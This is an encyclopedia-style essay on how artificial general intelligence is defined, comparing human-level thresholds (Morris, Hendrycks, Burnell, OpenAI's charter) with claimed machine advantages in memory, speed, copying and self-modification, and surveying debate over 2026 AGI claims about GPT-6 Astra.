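# Artificial general intelligence as human-level ability plus machine advantages in memory, speed and self-modification

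## The claim and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a human across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on which human to compare it with, which tasks count and how much the machine may cost to run, but nearly all of them set a threshold that a machine either reaches or does not. Much of the interest in AGI, and much of the worry about it, rests on the further idea that a mind running on a computer could have advantages people lack. It could have a large and exact memory and work at high speed, and it would not need sleep. Its owners could copy it, and it might be able to change its own design. A machine that matched people at every task and also had these advantages would be well ahead of any person.

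*Human level* is the standard of human performance that a definition of AGI uses as its threshold. A *machine advantage* is a benefit, beyond matching human ability, that a mind has because it runs on a computer. These advantages are a premise about what would follow once someone had built an AGI, and are normally not part of what "AGI" means.

Human-level ability and the machine advantages can exist separately. An AI that equalled a good engineer at every task, but needed a month of computing for each day of an engineer's work, would still count as AGI under any definition that ignores speed. A desktop computer from 1990 stores text without error and adds faster than anyone alive, but is far below human level. So evidence that a system has reached human level is not yet evidence that it is fast, cheap to copy or able to improve itself. Some definitions of AGI already require the machine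 to work as quickly and cheaply as a person. Under those definitions, listing speed as a further advantage partly counts the same thing twice.

### The vocabulary of present systems

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which performs one task or one family of tasks. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives chess playing, medical diagnosis and driving as examples, and notes that machines advanced much faster on such tasks than toward anything like general human intelligence.

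Most of today's general-purpose systems have a language model at their core, and a single model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. To write an answer, it uses its weights and the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its context window is the amount of text or other input it can take into account at once. A company can run a great many copies of an AI system from the same set of weights, and each running copy is called an instance.

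In a language model, memory depends largely on the weights and context window, and speed is measured partly in tokens per second. Copying means starting another instance. Self-modification, in its more ambitious forms, means that a system changes its own weights or architecture. The idea that a human-level machine would also have such advantages is much older than language models, and the people who first wrote about it had quite different machines in mind.

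### Turing, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing discussed both human-level machine ability and the advantages machines might have beyond it. His 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed a test for thinking. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, summarised thinking, for the purposes of that paper, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. This test sets only a human-level threshold. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said he expected machines to overtake people before long once they had begun to think. He added that machines would not die and could converse with each other to sharpen their wits, two advantages that do not depend on how clever any single machine is.

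People also converse to sharpen their wits, so Turing's remark about conversation does not by itself show that machines would have an advantage. In the 1962 essay, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that machines could communicate better than people. Human committees have to use speech, which is slow. Machines could exchange information so closely that they acted as one, and Good thought it would then be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several.

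The same essay roughly compares the costs of building such machines. If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, Good wrote, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that the date would be 1978. He also allowed that it might not happen, and that people might have to make do with machines that had a little intelligence and a vast amount of information. Such machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. They would have a machine's advantages in memory and speed without human-level ability, which makes them a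 useful comparison when thinking about language models.

Good's best-known statement came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 in the series *Advances in Computers*. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition starts well above human level and corresponds to what writers now call superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

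That leaves open how to get from a machine that equals a person to one that far surpasses a person. Good took up the question because of a remark B. V. Bowden made on British television in August 1962. Bowden thought a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because it is easier to produce a human brain by having a child. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He gave no calculation for the doubling, which is an important assumption about how much ability extra hardware adds.

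Good was more careful about particular machine advantages than many who came after him. He expected electronic components to be perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, but added that the brain works far more in parallel than any computer of the time. A machine could already store as many statements as a person learns in a lifetime, but Good thought the remarkable thing about human memory was recall, which storage alone would not reproduce.

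In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote in a one-sentence parenthesis that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. He did not argue for this at that point in the essay.

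Vinge called a mind weakly superhuman if it differed from a human-equivalent one only in speed. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than a faster clock. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at very high speed, would ever add up to a human insight. He also considered a machine that reached human equivalence on underpowered hardware and therefore ran slowly. He thought that far-fetched, since he expected the software to take so long to devise that ample hardware would exist first. Still, the case is coherent, and it shows that a machine with human-level ability need not be fast. Its speed depends on whether powerful enough hardware exists by the time the software is devised.

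### How the name arose

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in a discussion of arms races. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, Mark Gubrud asked how new technologies might upset the military balance. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. These systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.

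Gubrud's definition therefore already counts speed, one of the machine advantages, as part of the human-level threshold. He argued for the other advantages separately. A computer that could reason its way to a solution could do so without distraction, breaks or fatigue, with direct access to databases and fast calculation. Manufacturers could copy it without a twenty-year education, and could network the copies to work on one large problem. He concluded, "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." He then qualified this, saying that real systems would probably be only roughly human-like and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right about that, there may never be a time when a machine is exactly at human level and has yet to gain its advantages.

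Few people noticed Gubrud's usage, and the research field got its name separately. In the early 2000s Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book of papers on general machine intelligence with the working title "Real AI". He recalled in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that he found the title too edgy because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but used it because he had nothing better. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel says in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the book came out in 2005, while IBM gives 2007.

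The name that became standard, "artificial general intelligence", therefore contrasts general with narrow intelligence. It does not refer to memory, speed or copying, which helps explain why most definitions of AGI leave these advantages out, even when their authors later rely on them.

### Two catalogues of machine advantages

By the 2010s writers had begun to collect scattered remarks about machine advantages into lists, two of which became standard. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted the advantages into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and human handicaps, by which he meant biases and faulty heuristics that a machine might lack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), five of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital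 agents over biological agents* reprints the passage.

Sotala explicitly separated human-level ability from machine advantages, at least for hardware. He defined a digital mind's hardware advantage as whatever it has beyond the smallest configuration that gives it roughly the processing power and memory of a human brain. He considered any mind that runs on a computer, including uploads, which are hypothetical human minds transferred into software. An upload would be at human level by definition, so anything it gained from the transfer would be an advantage beyond that level. Sotala also measured advantages by their effect on "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, which depends on resources and allies as well as intelligence. A thousand copies of a mediocre mind have more optimization power than one copy, even if no copy is more intelligent.

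The entries that concern the five advantages in the popular version of the argument line up as follows.

| Advantage | Sotala | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Increased parallel power and memory (hardware) | Storage capacity (hardware); memory sharing (software) |
| Speed | Superior serial power (hardware) | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed (both hardware) |
| Freedom from fatigue | Modifiable motivation systems (self-improvement) | Reliability, lifespan, sensors (hardware) |
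| Copying | Copyability; transfer of skills (both co-operation) | Duplicability (software) |
| Self-modification | Improving algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation systems (all self-improvement) | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms (both software) |

Some of the advantages they listed fit none of these rows. Bostrom and Sotala both thought that copies with a single shared goal could avoid the conflicts of interest that hamper human groups, which Bostrom called goal coordination and Sotala called perfect co-operation. Bostrom also included the number of computing elements, since the skull limits how many a brain can hold. Sotala added better communication and freedom from the handicaps of human reasoning.

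Bostrom and Sotala disagree about fatigue, though the row on it doesn't show this. Bostrom attributed tirelessness to hardware, since brains tire after a few hours of work and microprocessors do not. Sotala attributed it to how the mind's motivation was designed. An upload would inherit human boredom, and its operators would have to edit the boredom out or keep restarting the upload from a rested copy, whereas an AGI might be built without boredom. Sotala's account seems better, because a program's work can get worse during a long task even if the chip running it never tires.

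A similar caution applies to several of Bostrom's hardware entries, which compare neurons with transistors and nerve fibres with optical links. These parts differ enormously, but a mind's speed also depends on how many steps it needs for a given thought. Neither author was measuring an existing system, and Sotala said it was an open question how far anyone could realise these advantages. The hardware entries on his list depend on hardware continuing to improve, and copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies. Nearly everything else on the list depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. He noted that if general intelligence were a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind might be slow and difficult even for the mind itself.

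People already work around the limits of a single brain by forming organisations. Sotala reported an argument by the researcher Bach that companies, universities and governments are intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would increase their power without changing its kind. Sotala replied that an organisation can do more work at once by adding people, but it cannot speed up any one chain of thought or design new mental modules for its members, and it tends to lose efficiency as it grows. This reply is stronger for speed and self-modification than for memory, since organisations have long kept archives.

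The list has hardly changed since. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), lists the "structural advantages" of an AI that competes with people. It would not tire, and more computing power would make it run faster. Its owners could copy it along with any expertise it had acquired, and could merge what different networks had learned. It could communicate at machine speed and modify itself faster and more deeply than any human can. Merging networks sounds the most modern, but it closely resembles Bostrom's memory sharing.

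Aguirre puts this list in a footnote to his definitions, so the machine advantages are formally not part of the threshold for AGI. His main text separates the two less strictly. To convey what AGI would be, he asks the reader to combine the ten most competent people they know of into one person, who also has a prodigious memory, works quickly, never tires and costs less than the minimum wage. The ten people illustrate his threshold, which is top expert performance on essentially all human cognitive tasks, while the memory, speed and tirelessness are machine advantages. Readers who take the whole description as the meaning of "AGI" will expect much more from the first system to qualify than readers who have only the threshold in mind.

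## What "at least human level" means

Writers disagree about where "human level" lies. Aguirre's threshold is top expert performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. Other definitions compare the machine with an ordinary adult or a well-educated one, so the same system could be past one threshold and far short of another. A definition also must specify which tasks count, whether the system must already perform them or only be able to learn them, and whether the time and cost of the work matter.

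### The main definitions

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a scale instead of a single human benchmark. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as 50% of those adults, an "expert" AGI at least as well as 90%, and a "virtuoso" AGI at least as well as 99%, while a "superhuman" AGI outperforms them all. A claim that AGI has arrived on this scale therefore needs to specify a level. The paper rates the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, roughly equal to an unskilled person.

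Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" more strictly, for a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A machine that equalled the median adult at everything would not qualify, because some humans have founded new branches of physics.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements: the system must be capable across different kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every action. Because "most" is open to interpretation, whether a system without a body could meet the definition depends on how one treats manual trades and whether one counts jobs, hours or wages.

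Some definitions don't compare AI with a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, includes one based on AI's measurable effect on the whole economy. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered treating an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject money as a measure because narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

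A system's performance on a task does not show how it acquired the skill. The system may have been trained on thousands of similar examples and may be unable to handle anything new. The book that Goertzel edited therefore required an AGI to be able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes that definition before setting out its own framework, in which learning is one of ten faculties. Definitions give less detail on time and cost, and several ignore both.

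| Definition | Which human | Which tasks | Performance or learning | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", with no further detail | Most economically valuable work | Performance, with high autonomy | Not stated, though "outperform" could cover both |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentiles of skilled adults | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Performance, with learning new skills among the tasks | Not part of the levels |
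| Hassabis | Humans in general, including the most gifted | Everything human cognition can do | Both, since people can learn | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Mostly performance; retaining new information carries 10% | Speed carries 10%; cost is left out |
| Burnell and colleagues | Percentiles of a sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties | Both; learning is one of the faculties | Speed is measured separately; cost is not a faculty |

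### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in turning "human level" into a number. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth across many abilities and depth in each. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of test results. The psychologists gave many tests to large groups of people and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to know many facts, and psychologists treat such a cluster as evidence of one broad ability. General intelligence is at the top of the classification, with the broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom.

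CHC theory covers more abilities than the AGI framework. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew's summary of the theory, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, used only ten. They left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They also left out specialist know-how, so a system does not need an accountant's or an electrician's training to qualify. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the AGI Score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

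They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters up to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit and prior knowledge do not solve | 0% | 7% |
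| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information in active attention | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
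| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the adaptation point. The adaptation test requires finding an unstated rule for sorting cards, using only feedback on whether each attempt was right or wrong.

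GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from reasoning and mathematics, and ten from images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not handle at all. GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some tasks and below it in others.

One weakness can lower a model's score under several headings. On a visual reasoning test discussed in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Khoja, who co-authored the AGI framework, and Hiscott think most of the remaining reasoning gap is a gap in perception. If they are right, better image processing would raise the scores for reasoning and working memory as well as vision, and the missing 43 points represent fewer separate problems than it appears from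 the table.

The framework consists of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two graders may arrive at different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. Their standard is also stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents a person who has mastered everything the framework tests, which they say is more than having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably fall short.

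Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead. A system could score 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Adding the scores lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero if any score were zero. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would score 0% by that method. The choice of method and weights affects how far away AGI looks, but a system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100% whichever is used.

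Khoja has forecast a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The weights matter again at that threshold, because a model could pass while missing nearly half the marks for long-term memory storage. When Khoja reposted the essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast. However, Hendrycks and colleagues have not published scores for any 2026 models, and on 19 August their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

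A more basic doubt is whether a theory of human abilities applies to machines. CHC theory describes which abilities go together in humans, and they may not go together in the same way in a neural network. A person who can repeat a story an hour later will usually remember some of it the next day, whereas a language model can repeat a story word for word from its context window and retain nothing once the session ends. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers need to test these relations separately in AI systems before treating a score as a measure of an underlying capacity. In one study of this kind, Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 language models on twelve tests and found that their abilities were interrelated. This supports the idea of a general factor in language models, but does not show that the same ten abilities underlie it as in humans. GPT-5's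 57% is therefore a reasonable summary of its performance on these tasks, but a much weaker guide to its performance on others.

### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to compare AI with real people instead of an imagined well-educated adult. They argue that existing efforts, including the AGI Score, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework also has ten parts, but it uses a different set. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

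Evaluators would give a system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They should keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). For each faculty, the evaluators would calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, giving a profile of ten percentiles.

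Burnell and colleagues think a system below the median on even one of the ten faculties is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want to scrutinize it further before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

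Few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be in the upper half on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share must be larger. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one person in eleven. A machine at the 51st percentile on every faculty would be unremarkable at each, but its abilities would be more even than most people's.

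No one has yet drawn up such a profile for a real system. Burnell and colleagues use hypothetical systems as examples because good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They don't count speed among the ten faculties, since it depends on hardware and network connections as well as thinking, but they want evaluators to measure it throughout.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and not only the language model at its core. The software that gives a model tools and manages its memory is called a harness. They admit that under this approach the same model will appear more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

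### Four difficult cases

These definitions would often classify a system the same way if it was good at everything, fast and cheap, but they differ on systems that have human-level ability but also a serious handicap.

A system that does everything as well as an expert but a hundred times more slowly would need more than four days for an hour's work. It would be AGI under Hassabis's definition, which has no time limit, and an "expert" on the scale of Morris and colleagues. Under the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would score somewhat below 90%, losing the ten points for speed and a few more elsewhere, such as those for conversation without long delays. Burnell and colleagues would record ten excellent percentiles and a very long response time, unless time limits on the tasks made it fail. OpenAI's charter gives no clear answer, because such a slow system could not outperform a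 paramedic but might outperform a mathematician working on a problem that has been open for decades.

A system that forgets everything each evening is a different kind of hard case. A person with severe amnesia can still reason, and few would deny that such a person has general intelligence, though they could not do most jobs. The forgetful system fails Hassabis's definition because people can remember yesterday. It would also get less than 100% on the AGI Score, though it might get slightly over 90%, since some of the long-term memory tests cover only things from earlier the same day. Whether it meets OpenAI's charter depends on how much valuable work it can do in single days connected by written notes. Burnell and colleagues count built-in tools as part of the system, so a built-in diary that it reads every morning could raise its percentile for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues, however,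 call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the weakness.

Suppose next that engineers build thousands of narrow programs, one for every known task, with a switchboard that sends each request to the right one. This bundle seems to meet definitions based on performance. Burnell and colleagues state that they care about what a system accomplishes and not how. If the tasks include learning an unfamiliar job, at least one of the programs must be a general learner, and the bundle is no longer a collection of narrow programs. If they do not, the bundle fails the definition in Goertzel's book when a user brings a problem that the engineers did not foresee. Private tests and novel reasoning problems would probably reveal this weakness too, which is a good reason to include them.

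Cost is the simplest of the four. A system that costs $500 an hour to match a person who earns $50 is still AGI under the definitions of Hassabis, Morris and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for an AI that performs almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous, because "outperform" may or may not take price into account. Good recognised that no employer would hire the expensive machine. But if computing became twenty times cheaper, the same machine would cost $25 an hour, half as much as the person, with no change in what it could do.

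### The claims of September 2026

The choice of definition became a public dispute on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. "Welcome to the AGI era," Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. He added that people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. He told the newsletter Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* notes that he had also dated AGI's arrival to March.

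OpenAI was more guarded in writing. Business Standard points out that the company did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore collected tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and looked for Astra's results on each. Its list includes Turing's imitation game and a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. It also includes ten tasks from the psychologist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight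 as strong evidence of generality.

Astra's published results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, it scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, calling Astra the best model the foundation had tested. But the foundation warned that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the test's puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules.

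For some of the older tests, such as the imitation game, the society had only results from earlier models. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute text conversations. The society also objected to crediting Astra with the abilities of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

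It concluded that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports. Some of the proposed tests had no comparable result, and a missing result is not a failure, so this conclusion is weaker than a finding that Astra is not AGI.

Others have since reached different verdicts. Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri, analysts at the research firm Forrester, classify Astra as an early form of competent AGI. They judged it on learning, collaboration and toolmaking, and allow for close human supervision. They acknowledge that Astra keeps what it learns only within a single session and still collaborates unreliably. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, prefers "jagged AGI", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*.

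Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts about Astra. Hopkins and Gualtieri count learning within a session toward AGI. Under the AGI Score, a system that keeps nothing between sessions loses most of the marks for long-term memory storage and cannot reach 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reached a similar result for the models that Hendrycks and colleagues had scored. If the standard is a well-educated adult, a system has to match that adult across the full range of abilities, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of long-term memory.

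The same results leave the question open under OpenAI's charter. A score of 41.4% or 59.3% does not by itself show whether people would have done better, and even if Astra clearly beat people at office tasks, those tasks are only part of the work that the charter calls economically valuable. The framework of Burnell and colleagues can't be used to answer the question either until someone tests Astra and a sample of people on the same private tasks.

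Some researchers treat generality as separate from level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. On this view, AGI arrived years before Astra, and "at least human level" was never part of the definition. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, wants more than today's systems offer. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn from far less reading than a person does and would not need vast computing power for a simple query. His threshold therefore includes efficient learning and modest computing needs, and Astra's test scores are weak evidence of either.

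Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. By his account, Astra has the machine advantage of speed but no ability that he lacks. Human-level ability would require Astra to be able to do everything Goertzel can, which his remark does not establish.

According to Diario TI, Brockman acknowledged in his Stratechery interview that definitions of AGI differ and that the moment of general agreement OpenAI had once imagined had not come.

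## Whether human ability is one level, and whether machine strengths add to it

The idea of human-level ability plus a computer's advantages assumes that people have a general level of ability for a machine to reach, and that a machine could reach it and still keep the speed, precision and tirelessness of a computer. Most definitions of AGI take the first assumption for granted, but several researchers argued against it in 2026.

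### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programmers can easily write software that plays far better than Carlsen, so they conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen seems good only compared with other people. Evolution fitted humans to survive in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy to them and chess feels hard. For computers, chess is easy and walking is hard, a pattern that AI researchers call Moravec's paradox.

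Goldfeder and colleagues think it is circular to call people general because an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, or because people can train for almost anything from plumbing to medicine. Both arguments consider only human tasks and leave out those that no amount of training would let a human do well.

Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had rejected this argument in December 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. They consider the brain general in the same sense as Turing's idealised computer, because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough time, memory or attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

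That reply seems right about actual people, but it matters less for AGI than it might appear. Most definitions only require a machine to match people at human cognitive tasks. We can still ask whether a machine plays chess as well as Carlsen, even though chess programs are stronger than he is. Goldfeder and colleagues mainly object that such definitions misuse the word "general", not that machines can't meet them.

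They do have an argument about what is feasible, which draws on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Computing power is also finite, so a system that spreads it over many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can harm performance on another. They therefore expect specialists to win, as AlphaFold did at predicting protein structures, and they say that the same AI should not handle both protein folding and laundry.

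However, the theorem's average includes problems with no pattern to learn, and the problems people care about are a small and highly structured subset. A general system also only has to match people to count as AGI, and people are very poor at predicting protein structures, so it doesn't have to beat AlphaFold. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves accept that one system could contain many specialised parts and send each query to the right one. Such a system could satisfy a definition based on performance.

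Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, but they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. They reject human level as a target, but their own target is higher. A system that met it would also meet any definition of AGI that accepts the ability to learn a task in place of already performing it.

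### Human level as an incomplete description

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a more formal objection. He defines the generality of a system A as its expected score Π(τ, A; B) on a task τ drawn at random from some distribution, given a budget B of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. Until someone specifies all of these, the claim that a system is general is neither true nor false. Calling a system "human-level" doesn't specify any of them, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the scores. Majumdar concludes that the phrase describes a sociological comparison rather than a formal property of problem-solving.

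The distribution of tasks can determine whether a machine or a person scores higher overall. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 40 in office work, while a person scores 60 and 80. If half the tasks are mathematical, the person is ahead by 70 to 67.5. If 60% are mathematical, the machine is ahead by 73 to 68, although neither's abilities have changed. Majumdar proves that if a system's performance collapses on some tasks, an arbitrarily small shift towards those tasks can be enough to stop it from qualifying as AGI.

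This problem goes away if the machine is at least as good as the person at both tasks, because its overall score is then at least as high under any weighting. Definitions that require human performance on every task therefore don't need to choose weights. They still need to specify the people, the tasks and the budget, as Burnell and colleagues try to do. Majumdar's objection is a good reason to distrust a claim that a system is "human-level" without such details, but it doesn't rule out a carefully specified threshold.

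### Whether AI has a general factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense, to mean a single factor, *g*, that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI, treating models as the test-takers. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers had published fewer than half of the possible scores, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which test broad knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

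Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This sum, called the first component, accounted for 90% of the variation among the 19 models, compared with typically 40 to 60% in human test batteries.

Part of that figure arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%. He then compared the results with 10,000 random shuffles of the data. The first component was far stronger than chance would produce, and he could not confirm a second. This supports the earlier finding by Ilić and Gignac.

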